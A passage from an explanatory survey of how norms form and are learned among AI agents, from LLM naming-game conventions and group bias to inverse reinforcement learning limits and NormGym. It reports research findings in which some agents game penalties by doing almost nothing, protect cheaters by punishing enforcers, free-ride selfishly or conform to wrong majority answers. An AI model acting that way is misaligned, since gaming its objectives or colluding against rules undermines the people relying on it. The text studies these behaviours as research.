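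A group might change its norms more easily if members could look them up. *Altared Environments* (Trivedi et al., 2024) added an altar to the berry game that displays the approved colour. The experimenters chose red and rewarded agents for shooting anyone who wasn't red, so the norm did not emerge from the agents' behaviour. More than 95 per cent of the field became a single crop, whether the altar displayed the rule or the rule was hidden. Groups with the altar earned more and kept punishing free-riders, while groups with the hidden rule largely stopped punishing.

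Trivedi and colleagues argue that human groups can keep cooperating when their circumstances change because they have an authoritative source of rules, such as a chief or a court. *Altared Environments* doesn't test this with its agents, because the altar always displayed red. The agents could have learned to punish everyone who wasn't red without learning to follow whatever colour the altar showed. Switching the altar to green after training would show which they had learned.

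Cheang and colleagues (2025) changed norms during training in games where individual and group interests partly conflict. They found that more frequent updates and harsher punishments tended to produce better outcomes. In tests with language models, *NormGym* kept each norm fixed, and Li and colleagues leave changing norms to future work. But Quadir reports in *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help* that groups of language models can reach tipping points in their conventions.

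*ConventionPlay* (2026) trains an agent to lead its partners to a better convention by having it practise with partners that differ in which conventions they can follow. The agent learns to test what a partner can do, lead if the partner can follow a better convention, and otherwise adapt to the partner's convention. This could help in a group whose members already know how to coordinate on something better and are willing to follow. But an agent that tried to lead a blue group to red would also have to persuade agents that prefer green, and the others would have reason to shoot it for planting the wrong colour.

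## Norms that form among language models

The berry-planting agents had learned nothing from people, so any poor custom they settled on was their own. Language models, however, are trained on text that describes many human customs before they interact with each other. When a group of them adopts a rule, the rule may come from that text, from the researchers' instructions or from the interaction, and researchers can't tell which from the rule alone.

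### Twenty-four agents choose a letter

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, used the naming game, in which players try to choose the same name without discussing it. The 24 agents were copies of the same language model. At each step, two randomly selected agents each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see the choices and points from their own last five encounters.

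The researchers told the agents to maximise their points, but didn't tell them that they belonged to a group or that their partners changed. They also shuffled the list of letters for every agent in every encounter, so that agents couldn't coordinate by always picking the first one.

Matches were rare at first, but groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agreed on one letter by round 15. Groups of Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

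When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, groups always settled on A, because individual agents overwhelmingly preferred A before interacting. That convention came almost entirely from training. To test whether interaction adds a preference of its own, Ashery and colleagues needed options that individual agents had no preference between. They offered only Q and M, and asked agents with no memory to choose, 10,000 times for most models. No model significantly favoured either letter. Yet with every model, groups settled on one letter more often than the other.

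### How neutral members make a biased group

Ashery and colleagues traced this bias through the first three encounters of a Llama 3.1 agent. In its first encounter, the agent chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is consistent with having no preference. Afterwards it almost always kept a letter that had matched and dropped one that hadn't. It did this equally for both letters, so its second choice was still balanced, with 48.7 per cent for M.

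The difference appeared in the third encounter, when the agent had two results to consider. The table shows how often it then chose the letter its latest partner had played.

| First two encounters | Latest partner played M | Latest partner played Q |
|---|---|---|
| Two mismatches | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| A match, then a mismatch | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| A mismatch, then a match | 100% | 99.6% |
| Two matches | 99.9% | 98.9% |

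The agent followed a partner to M more readily than to Q, especially after two mismatches. If it had treated the letters alike, the two columns would be the same. Averaged over all eight cases, it chose M 56.3 per cent of the time.

Interaction then enlarges this small lead. If two agents each choose M 56.3 per cent of the time, they match on M in about 32 per cent of encounters and on Q in about 19 per cent. Agents keep letters that have matched, so more of them play M next time, and matches on M become even more likely.

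Asking each agent alone for a letter would not reveal the bias, because it appears only when an agent has a mixed record. The researchers' instructions gave the agents a reason to match, and the agents acquired mixed records by interacting. The instructions treated Q and M alike, so the uneven response to those records presumably came from training, but nobody knows what in the training produced it.

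The convention is arbitrary but not inefficient, since both letters earn the same points. It is not a social norm in the sense used here, because both players lose points for a mismatch but nobody disapproves.

### Larger groups and loaded words

In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) replaced the letters with eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his". They measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible sequence of recent encounters, and used these probabilities to simulate groups of many sizes.

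Interaction between agents could strengthen a preference, create one or reverse it. Individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The agents were only trying to match a partner's word, so their choices aren't evidence of how they would treat people. Still, a developer who tests only one agent could misjudge even the direction of a group's bias.

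A few lucky early matches could decide which word won in a small group, but luck averaged out in larger groups, so the same word won more often. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs won by "African" rose from 63 to 100 per cent as the groups grew. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

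*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) separates the majority's influence on agents from their built-in preference for an option. In groups of 20 to 500 agents, the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew with group size, while the built-in preference tended to weaken. If the majority's influence was strong enough, it could keep a group on an option that its members would not choose alone.

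### Overturning a convention

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly groups held to their conventions. After a group had agreed on Q or M, the researchers added agents that always played the other letter. The share of these agents needed to convert the rest of the group ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3 (about one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent with Llama 2. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent.

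Groups switched letters more easily when the switch was toward the letter they already preferred. Llama 3.1 groups that started with everyone playing the less preferred letter switched without any committed agents. These results don't show how many committed agents it would take to move a group from a worse convention to a better one, because neither letter was better.

### Interaction or recall?

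Language models' training data probably includes published coordination experiments. Barrie and Törnberg argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) that the agents may simply have reproduced those results. They showed 14 models the rules of the game and asked each one ten times what the game resembled. Most models identified it as a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Many, though fewer, also predicted that the players would converge.

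Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code made agents cut their list of names down to the last one that matched, which would make agreement trivial. Ashery and colleagues respond in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that this rule is a standard part of the naming game and treats all names alike, so it can't explain why groups favour one. The follow-up provides further evidence against the objection, since nearly all groups still agreed when agents simply added the latest encounter to memory and dropped the oldest.

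On recall, the reply makes several points:

- When asked, every model assumed that it was playing against one partner rather than a population. A player who followed the models' advice and stuck with the first successful name would make it harder for the group to agree, because different pairs start with different names.
- Committed agents could overturn a convention, so the others were responding to what they saw and not following a script.
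- Groups of different models favoured different letters, and Llama 3.1 groups sometimes abandoned an established one.

The bias between Q and M is the hardest result to explain as recall, since it is difficult to see which published experiment would have taught Llama 3.1 to favour M after two mismatches. Agreement itself is weaker evidence against recall, because a model could have learned from text to repeat what works and copy a partner after a failure, and a group of such models would converge even without any information that they were in a group. Ashery and colleagues accept that agents may have learned such a strategy from text, but they claim that the group's agreement still has to arise through interaction.

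In a case study from *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026), five agents made up words for five unfamiliar objects and agreed on one word for each within 200 rounds. They can't have remembered those words from training, but they might still have recognised the kind of game, which could help explain why they agreed.

A better test changes the payoffs so that the published result is no longer the most profitable one. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, but people still tend to reject offers below about a third. In the changed version, a player who rejected an offer received 40 points. Offers of 33 and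 37 therefore distinguish a player who copies people, and would accept them, from one who follows the payoffs, and would reject them.

Of twelve models, only one, which had been trained to reason, consistently rejected offers below 40 and accepted the rest. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, as a player copying people would. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, even 10 points when rejecting the offer would have earned it 40, so it followed neither the payoffs nor the human pattern. These are open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so stronger models may do better.

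The same reversal works for the naming game if partners earn points for choosing different names. Agents that recite the published result would still converge on one name, while agents that follow the points would not. A failure to converge would rule out simple recitation, but the agents could still have learned how to respond to wins and losses from human text. To check that, researchers would have to control the training data, for example by training otherwise identical models with and without texts about coordination.

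Bin Tareaf's own naming game shows another way to mistake shared training for negotiation. At first, all the agents saw the names in the same order. When each agent got its own order, for seven of the eight models tested, groups still agreed every time but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Bin Tareaf attributes the quick agreement largely to preferences that copies of one model share.

### When punishers get punished

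In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) let seven GPT-4 agents punish each other, which the naming game does not allow. Each agent could take a test, which earned 50 points on average, or cheat, which earned about 30 more. All the agents then learned who had cheated and took turns discussing the results. During the discussion, an agent could give up 20 points to deduct 90 from another.

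The researchers assigned each agent a level of boldness and of vengefulness from 1 to 7. Punishment was common only when both were high, and even then it varied greatly from run to run. In two of the ten runs with bold, vengeful agents, almost every agent cheated, and those that punished cheating were punished in turn. The other agents judged that punishing anyone when everybody cheated disrupted order. In two other runs, a cheater retaliated after an honest agent punished another cheater, and in two more, no agent punished anyone.

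Horiguchi and colleagues call this a kind of metanorm, the political scientist Robert Axelrod's term for a norm about enforcing norms. Under Axelrod's metanorm, people punish those who fail to punish cheats, which supports the rule against cheating. The agents in these two runs instead protected cheating.

The payoffs don't show that this norm is harmful, although it sounds harmful. They list no loss to anyone else when an agent cheats. A group that always cheated and never punished would average 80 points per agent, compared with 50 for an honest group, and each punishment destroys 110 points. If anything, enforcing honesty was wasteful in this game. The agents' disapproval of cheating probably came from what they had learned about the word in training, since the scores didn't justify it.

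The agents' boldness and vengefulness came from their instructions. Their interactions determined whom they punished, but the ten runs also differed in the agents' exact traits, test scores and speaking order, all of which were partly random. Two runs with one model show that agents can turn against punishers, but not how often they would do so without such instructions.

### Cooperating like people, enforcing differently

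In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, agents chose between an institution that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. Each then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to their institution's pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among its members. With all seven in one institution, each contributed token returned only about 0.23 tokens to the giver but 1.6 to the group, which made the game a social dilemma.

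An agent in the institution with sanctions could spend a token to give another agent one token or take three away. The table compares some of the models with people who played a similar game.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose the institution with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
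| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Llama 3.3 contributed about as much as people did, but it enforced contributions with rewards and hardly ever punished. Its contributions alone would suggest that it had inherited the human norm, but they don't show this difference in enforcement. Rewarding was also less wasteful, since a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens.

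Models trained to reason contributed less. o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of its decisions, and its stated reason was that giving nothing maximised its own payoff. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had explained the payoffs and called the situation "a public goods game", but had not told the agents to maximise anything. Economics textbooks often pair that term with the conclusion that a selfish player should contribute nothing. Llama 3.3 and o1-mini mostly kept their different patterns when the researchers described the game as a story, so the name alone probably doesn't explain the difference. These are all older models, and the researchers ran some of the reasoning models only once.

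When punishment was the only sanction, Bin Tareaf's agents often paid to use it. In four of the nine models for which a comparison was possible, the option to punish lowered final contributions, in one case by about half of what agents had available to give. Contributions fell most in the models that spent most on punishment. In the Melbourne experiments, by contrast, punishment raised contributions even when giving was wasteful. Developers can't assume that sanctions will affect language models the same way they affect people.

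As in the moral dilemmas, the order of the options affected the models' choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, reversing it reduced one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points.

### Favouring one's own group

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, separated the effects of instructions and interaction more directly. Eight agents, divided into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold, played ten rounds in which each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then tested the agents separately in single decisions, with and without the group names and the record of earlier rounds. Favouritism is the number of points an agent gives to its own group's member minus the number it gives to the other, so

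label effect = favouritism with names only − favouritism with neither names nor record

history effect = favouritism with names and record − favouritism with names only

When agents had to give away all ten points, group labels alone had a large effect in most models, and the history added little. But when agents could keep points for themselves, the typical label effect fell from about 6 points to 2 among models that had one, and the history effect reached roughly 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of 15 OpenAI models. Earlier studies used only the version in which agents could not keep points, so their results may reflect a feature of the task rather than group loyalty.

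Chen tested what agents learned from the record by replacing it with invented ones. In one, each group favoured itself; in another, everyone divided the points equally; and in a third, the agent's own group favoured the other group.

| Model | Groups favour themselves | Equal division | Own group favours the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +6.4 | +0.8 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +9.0 | +0.2 | −9.0 |
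| GPT-6 Astra | +5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Most models did whatever they had seen their group do. In live play, GPT-6 Astra divided the points equally in 590 of 592 decisions, but its equal opening moves had created the record it then followed. When it was given a record of favouritism, it favoured its own group too. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own.

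Human text therefore gave most of these agents a tendency to conform, but not a fixed rule of favouring their own side. That tendency can preserve fair or unfair customs. The group's first moves determine which custom its members copy, and language models' first moves depend heavily on their training.

Chen makes the strong claim for only nine models, because rewriting the instructions in plain prose could remove the history effect in smaller models. Most models also gave more weight to an individual's conduct than to the group's, and favoured a generous outsider over a stingy member of their own group.

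### Norms without a scoreboard

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers decided what the agents could gain or lose. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that such experiments can show that language models can sustain norms, but not which norms they would form on their own. If agents earn points for matching, the payoffs largely explain why they match.

They propose three tests for a norm:

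1. Behaviour in the group becomes more uniform.
2. The pattern depends on how members react to each other. To check this, researchers remove the agents' means of rewarding or penalising one another and see whether the pattern disappears. A pattern that outlasts the reactions still counts if they once maintained it in that group.
3. Groups that start under similar conditions can settle on different patterns.

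By their reckoning, the groups choosing letters pass all three tests, though they pass the third only weakly because of the bias towards certain letters. Their definition of a norm is broader than the one used here and includes conventions. The very large groups that Flint and colleagues simulated fail the third test because the same word wins every time. Chen's single decisions would fail the second test on their own, since nobody could respond to them.

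Anagnou and Salge also apply their tests to an experiment in which a model saw several scripted participants give the same wrong answer to a question that it could answer correctly alone. The model often switched to their answer. The participants were only lines of text and couldn't reward or penalise it, so this was not a norm among agents, and no one had told the model to conform. Anagnou and Salge suggest that it reproduced a habit that social pressure once maintained among the people who wrote its training data. Fine-tuning reduced the habit, sharply in some models, which suggests that it came from pretraining. By contrast, the omission bias in the Llama comparison appeared only after fine-tuning.

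An agent that buys supplies for a company may be told to "get a good deal" while its training inclines it to help the seller's agent, and neither aim is scored. The norms that form among many such agents would depend on which aim they act on. To study this, Anagnou and Salge recommend comparing groups that play for points with groups that have only loose instructions, and comparing pretrained models with their fine-tuned versions. Researchers would also need to record both what agents say and what they do, because an agent may apologise for breaking a rule and then break it again.

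## Telling useful rules from pointless or harmful ones

A newcomer to a group, whether a person or an AI system, can learn from the members' behaviour which rules they follow. To decide which rules are worth keeping, the newcomer also has to know what the rules achieve, and the members' behaviour is much weaker evidence of that than of which rules they follow.

### Three reasons to wear a tie

Suppose a man wears a tie to work every day. He may like ties, or he may dislike them but fear a reprimand from his manager. He may also wrongly believe that clients expect him to wear one. An assistant that used inverse reinforcement learning would try to infer the reward behind his behaviour, and how it should help him depends on which explanation is right.

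| Why he wears a tie | What would help him | When he would stop |
|---|---|---|
| He likes ties | More ties | If his taste changed |
| He fears a reprimand | Knowing when the manager is away | On days without the manager |
| He is wrong about the clients | Learning what clients think | Once he knew the truth |

Records of ordinary working days fit all three explanations, however many days the assistant observes. A day without the manager would show whether the man wears a tie out of fear, but not whether he likes ties or is wrong about the clients.

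Many systems get around this problem by assuming that people are noisily rational, meaning that a person chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Better actions are then more likely, and mistakes are random. But a mistake that someone makes every morning isn't random, and the system will treat it as a preference. If everyone in an office wore a tie only because they wrongly thought the others approved of ties, the system would infer that they all liked ties.

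### Any behaviour fits any wish

Could a learner manage without assuming anything about how rational people are? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it could not. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The person's policy is then

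π = p(R)

They assume the learner already knows this policy completely, including what the man would do on days without his manager, and only has to split it into a planner and a reward. They proved that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always some planner that produces that policy from that reward. The table applies their examples to the man with the tie, and the last row assumes he really wears it out of fear.

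| Planner | Reward | What this implies about the man |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the same behaviour for every reward | Always 0 | He wants nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | All he wants is to do exactly what he does |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He hates everything he does |
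| The true planner, reversed | The true reward, reversed | He longs for reprimands and always acts so as to avoid them |

An assistant that believed the last explanation would try to get him reprimanded. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem to show that no cautious compromise is safe. Whatever the assistant does, under some possible reward function it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function.

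The older ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best, so a learner that can't tell the original rewards from the doubled ones will still act correctly. The learner can resolve other ambiguities by watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments, but this doesn't necessarily work with an irrational person, because a suitable planner can explain whatever they do in each environment.

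When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. Any explanation that reproduces the man's behaviour must contain enough information to generate his policy. The first three in the table need little more than that, so they are close to the shortest possible. The fourth needs only a couple of minus signs more than the true explanation. These results hold for any programming language that can express such operations briefly, though someone could invent a strange language in which the true explanation was a single symbol.

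Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is much more complex than the first three. They point out that it would have to specify every human bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so a description of the behaviour alone may not contain this information.

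The conjecture is open to challenge. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that reproduces it might use wishes and plans. The argument also seems to imply that simplicity can't guide physicists to better laws, since they could describe the universe as an empty beginning followed by a law that exactly the observed events then occur. Yet simplicity still seems to guide them. One answer is that physicists mainly want to predict events. All the explanations of the man predict his behaviour equally well, but an assistant also has to decide what to help him get.

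Even if the conjecture is wrong, the reversed explanation remains a problem. A common way to favour simplicity is to halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its program. If reversing both signs took three bits, the true explanation would be only eight times as probable as its opposite, a small margin for deciding whether someone wants something or wants to avoid it.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must share assumptions about what people want and how they make mistakes. A learner would need similar assumptions, which it could not get from observation alone.

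Learning the biases from data has had mixed results. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a system to learn how a person plans as well as what the person wants. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the learned planner was only approximate, and the harm from the approximation far outweighed the benefit of learning. They recommend combining flexible methods with what psychologists know about biases.

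Some biases make people easier to understand. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so a learner can't tell from their choice which one is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. A learner that knows it is watching an optimist can therefore learn more than it could from a rational person.

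### When more evidence doesn't help

The same difficulty arises when a learner knows that a rule exists and wants to know whether it is useful. Suppose it considers two possibilities, that the rule prevents harm or that it is silly, and thinks them equally likely. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after each observation:

new odds = old odds × P(observation if the rule is useful) / P(observation if it is silly)

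If members obey the rule and punish breaches just as often in both cases, the fraction is 1, so odds that start even will still be even after a million observations.

Seeing what happens after a breach can change the learner's odds that the rule is useful. Suppose harm follows a breach with probability 0.6 if the rule is useful. If the rule is silly, the probability is still 0.1, because accidents happen anyway. The probability that a breach is harmless is then 0.4 for a useful rule and 0.9 for a silly one.

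| Harmless breaches seen | Chance that the rule is useful |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 8% |

After three harmless breaches, a single harmful one would raise the chance back to about 35 per cent. A learner can therefore find out more from a few breaches than from any amount of obedience. But if members break the rule once in a thousand opportunities, a learner has to watch about 3,000 opportunities to see three breaches, so better enforcement makes it harder to find out what a rule is for.

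A learner can also be misled by what happens when people break a rule. If the harm takes months to appear, like the vitamin deficiency that cooking maize with ash prevents, the learner may see harm after only 15 per cent of breaches of a useful rule. Three apparently harmless breaches should then lower its estimate of the chance that the rule is useful from 50 per cent to just 46, but a learner that expected to see the harm at once would wrongly lower it to 8. People may also choose safe moments to break rules. If drivers roll through stop signs only when the road is empty, a learner can't tell much from this about what would happen on a busy road.

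Single breaches can also mislead a learner, because breaking a rule once can have a different effect from abolishing it. During the pollution alerts in Eugene, one extra car did almost no harm, so a learner that judged the no-driving norm by single breaches would classify it as silly. In the A/B game, a member of the B group who plays A leaves both players with nothing, so every breach looks harmful. The learner would correctly learn that matching matters, but not that the whole group could do better with A.

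### Inferring rules that everyone shares

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built their norm-learning agents around the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann recommend. Each learner assumes that the other agents want apples, dislike effort, plan sensibly, and all follow the same rules. When an agent walks past an apple on someone else's land, the learner can't explain this by self-interest, but it can by a rule against taking other people's apples.

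Each of the 68 possible rules is either a prohibition or an obligation. A prohibition forbids a type of action if it would have a particular result, such as moving onto a square with someone else's apple. An obligation has a trigger, a required result and a deadline. For example, cleaners who find the river more than 30 per cent dirty must clean it within 20 steps.

The learner starts by giving each rule a 5 per cent probability. It calculates how valuable each possible action would be to an agent that followed the rule, and predicts that agents will prefer the more valuable actions. It then compares this prediction with what agents do and updates the rule's probability. In the main learning test, it began to obey a rule once that probability reached 95 per cent. To get there, the odds in favour of the rule have to rise from 1:19 to 19:1, a factor of 361. If each observed action were twice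 as likely with the rule as without it, nine observations would be enough.

This is why the agents could learn in a few hundred steps what reinforcement learners need millions of steps to learn. Their speed depends partly on evaluating each rule as if it were the only one, because 68 rules have about 300 billion billion possible combinations. This shortcut can give two similar rules credit for the same behaviour.

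When the group had five real rules, 47 per cent of the rules the learner had adopted after 75 steps were real, but by step 300 the share had fallen to 32 per cent. The learner adopted more real rules as it kept watching, but its number of false rules grew by a larger proportion. When the group had just one real rule, the final share was 6 per cent.

The learner also made the opposite mistake of underestimating a real rule, which required farmers to pay cleaners in apples. Farmers had to run after a cleaner to pay and often failed, and the learner counted the missed payments as evidence against the rule. As a result, its average belief in the rule was only 40 per cent after 300 steps.

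Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran the same world with and without the five rules and found that, together, the rules clearly helped the group. With them, total reward kept rising and most of the apple fields stayed productive, whereas without them the fields quickly dried out. The learner didn't make this comparison, and its formula for updating beliefs has no term for whether a rule benefits anyone. Newcomers who replaced older agents learned the same way, so the cleaning rule's usefulness didn't stop groups from forgetting it.

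The learner assumes that everyone shares the same rules, which lets it combine evidence from all the agents. It also assumes that the other agents already know the rules for certain, which is false when they are guessing too. In the experiment with three agents and no established rules, each agent treated the others' trial behaviour as evidence, and a ban on moving while facing east was among the rules that emerged in nearly half of the 13 runs. Assuming shared rules would also mislead the learner in human groups whose members follow different rules, or obey one that most of them privately reject.

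Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that their agents can't reason about a norm's function and decide when it makes sense to follow it, as people can. They suggest that artificial agents might follow learned rules in familiar situations and reason about the rules' purpose in new ones.

### What language models conclude in NormGym

In the *NormGym* tests by Li and colleagues, language models had to infer unfamiliar rules without a list of candidates. After every step, the model gave its guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess. The 50 norms, in four families, covered where agents may go, how they may move, how they queue, and who may use which seats and doors. All are silly, so the tests measure whether a model can find and follow a rule, but not whether it can recognise a useful one.

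Another model rated the accuracy of each written belief. The stronger models improved quickly in the first 50 steps, then mostly stopped improving while their beliefs were still incomplete. They kept breaking the norm and getting punished for the remaining 150 steps, so they still had evidence to learn from.

Many also believed in rules that didn't exist. Claude Opus 5, which had the highest success rate, often listed four or more rules at the end. Of all the rules it listed, 43 per cent were spurious and another 29 per cent repeated its instructions. In one case it correctly described a queue that bent to the left, but added a required route to the exit and several areas to avoid. A false prohibition can be hard to unlearn, because an agent that obeys it never finds out that breaking it goes unpunished. The agent would have to notice others breaking it without punishment, and the models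 were poor at learning from others.

Prompt design may explain part of this weakness. At each step, the models received a picture and a text description. The text mentioned any punishment the model had just received, and its memory recorded those punishments too, but other agents' violations seem to have appeared only as red marks in the picture. Testing a version that described everyone's violations in words would show how much of the weakness comes from difficulty reading the picture.

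People did better, but by an uncertain margin. Fifty participants tried two norms each, from a selection of 25, and Li and colleagues report the best result for each norm. These best results averaged 88 per cent, compared with 55.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5 on all 50 norms. About four people tried each norm, so the typical participant may have done much worse than the best one. Li and colleagues included people mainly to check that the tasks were possible.

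To find out whether training would help, they fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on several exercises and then tested it on norms it had not seen.

| Exercise | Accuracy on the exercise, before and after | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.0% |
| Choosing the norm from a list | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choosing a permitted action | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% |
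| Judging another agent's action | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Choosing and judging actions | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% |

The model improved at every exercise but applied little of this skill when it had to discover a norm on its own. It still hardly changed its beliefs after seeing others obey or get punished. A larger model might gain more from the same training.

Li and colleagues also trained agents from scratch by reinforcement learning. Without penalties, the simpler of two designs completed every task in the familiar café but usually broke the norm in doing so. With penalties for violations and collisions, it completed only 10.7 per cent of its goals and spent more than half of its steps waiting. The share of tasks it completed without a violation barely changed, rising from 6.7 to 8.0 per cent. The penalised agents seem to have learned to avoid punishment by doing very little, which requires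 no understanding of the rule.

### Braking because the light is on

The assumptions a policy learns by imitation aren't written down, so false ones are harder to notice. In an example from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine's *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), a network learns to drive from recordings that show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, so it may learn to brake only when the light is on. The car would then never brake, because the light stays off until it does. If the recordings leave out the dashboard, the network has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead, and it drives better.

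This is a spurious correlation, but collecting more recordings won't remove it, because the light comes on every time the driver brakes. Tests on fresh recordings won't reveal it either. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment in which a policy given the car's past positions predicted the recorded actions better than one without them. When the two policies drove, the first covered little more than half as much distance as the second and had nearly twice as many collisions.

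The researchers train a network that can ignore any combination of its inputs, and then test which combination it should use. They either let versions that use different inputs act and compare their total rewards, or find situations in which the versions disagree and ask an expert what to do. In two simple control tasks, both methods identified the true causes of the expert's actions, and the first needed only tens of trial runs. In three Atari games, the first method improved the scores, but asking the expert didn't help. The researchers had added the misleading information to these tasks, so the results don't show that the solution works on real roads.

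A learner of norms can find out what people respond to by asking an expert, and what achieves a goal by comparing rewards. An Awá arrow-maker, for example, would confirm that feathers must be dark. When the learner compares rewards, colour won't matter if the reward is a straight flight, but it will if the reward includes the neighbours' reactions.

Causal confusion is still a problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several cases, including driving policies that learn a stopped car stays stopped. Researchers have had to either fix each case separately or repeatedly ask an expert, which is expensive. Learning from ratings doesn't avoid the problem, according to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022). In three robot tasks, systems that learned rewards from people's choices between pairs of recorded behaviours rewarded the wrong features, even with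 many comparisons.

### Data that would separate the cases

To tell whether a rule is useful, pointless or harmful, a learner needs observations that would differ between those cases. The most direct way to get them is to suspend the rule for a whole group and measure what changes.

| Observation | Useful rule | Silly rule | Harmful rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members obey and punish breaches | Yes | Yes | Yes |
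| The group suspends the rule | Members do worse | Little changes, apart from the effort saved | Members do better |

An office manager could choose weeks at random and announce that nobody will be reprimanded for going without a tie during them. Random choice matters because people who decide for themselves when to drop the rule may do so only when it is safe. The manager could also see who still wears a tie without fear of a reprimand, and could then tell half of the staff what clients really think to identify those who had been mistaken. A short trial could still miss slow effects. If silly rules help members learn who will enforce the important ones, as in the 2018 simulation, the damage from dropping a silly rule might appear only when the group's confidence was next in doubt.

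Testing some rules this way would be unethical. A researcher who asked cooks to leave the ash out of their maize could make them ill. Comparing groups that already follow the rule with groups that don't is safer, but the groups may also differ in other ways. Suppose 2 per cent of people get pellagra in villages that live on maize and use ash, and 1 per cent in villages that eat little maize and don't use it. Comparing only these rates would suggest that ash causes the disease. It would be fairer to compare villages that eat equal amounts of maize, or the same village before and after it adopted the practice.

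Both approaches depend on measuring the right outcomes for long enough. In the destructive contribution game, recording only the players' contributions and not their earnings would have hidden the harm. A full account would also include the losses from punishment and any benefits that outsiders tend to overlook, such as what arrow-making means to Awá men. Even with all these measurements, someone has to decide how much each outcome counts.

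Asking people for their opinions both publicly and anonymously, as in the wine-tasting experiment, helps show whether they support a rule or only comply with it. If the two sets of answers differ widely, a developer has reason not to treat obedience as approval. But a rule that people privately reject may still protect them. For example, cooks who know the ash only as a tradition might well say in private that it is a waste of time.

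## Corrections, and who decides which norms to keep

A developer who knows that a rule is harmful still has to keep a policy from learning it. More recordings or ratings won't do this, because both train the policy towards what the group already does or approves of. The developer can instead write moral terms into the reward, search for better rules and test them on people, have an authority announce the rules, or let people's judgements determine which versions of a system get copied. Each of these methods still requires somebody to decide what counts as better.

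### Moral terms in the reward

Tennant and colleagues place methods on a scale from rules that programmers write in advance to morality that a system learns entirely from people, and they argue for combining the two. Rules can conflict, as in an Isaac Asimov story where a robot endangers its human colleagues by standing still, because moving in either direction would make it more likely to break one of its laws. Learning alone can produce inefficient norms. In a hybrid method, the developer states a principle as a reward, and the agent learns by trial and error how to act on it.

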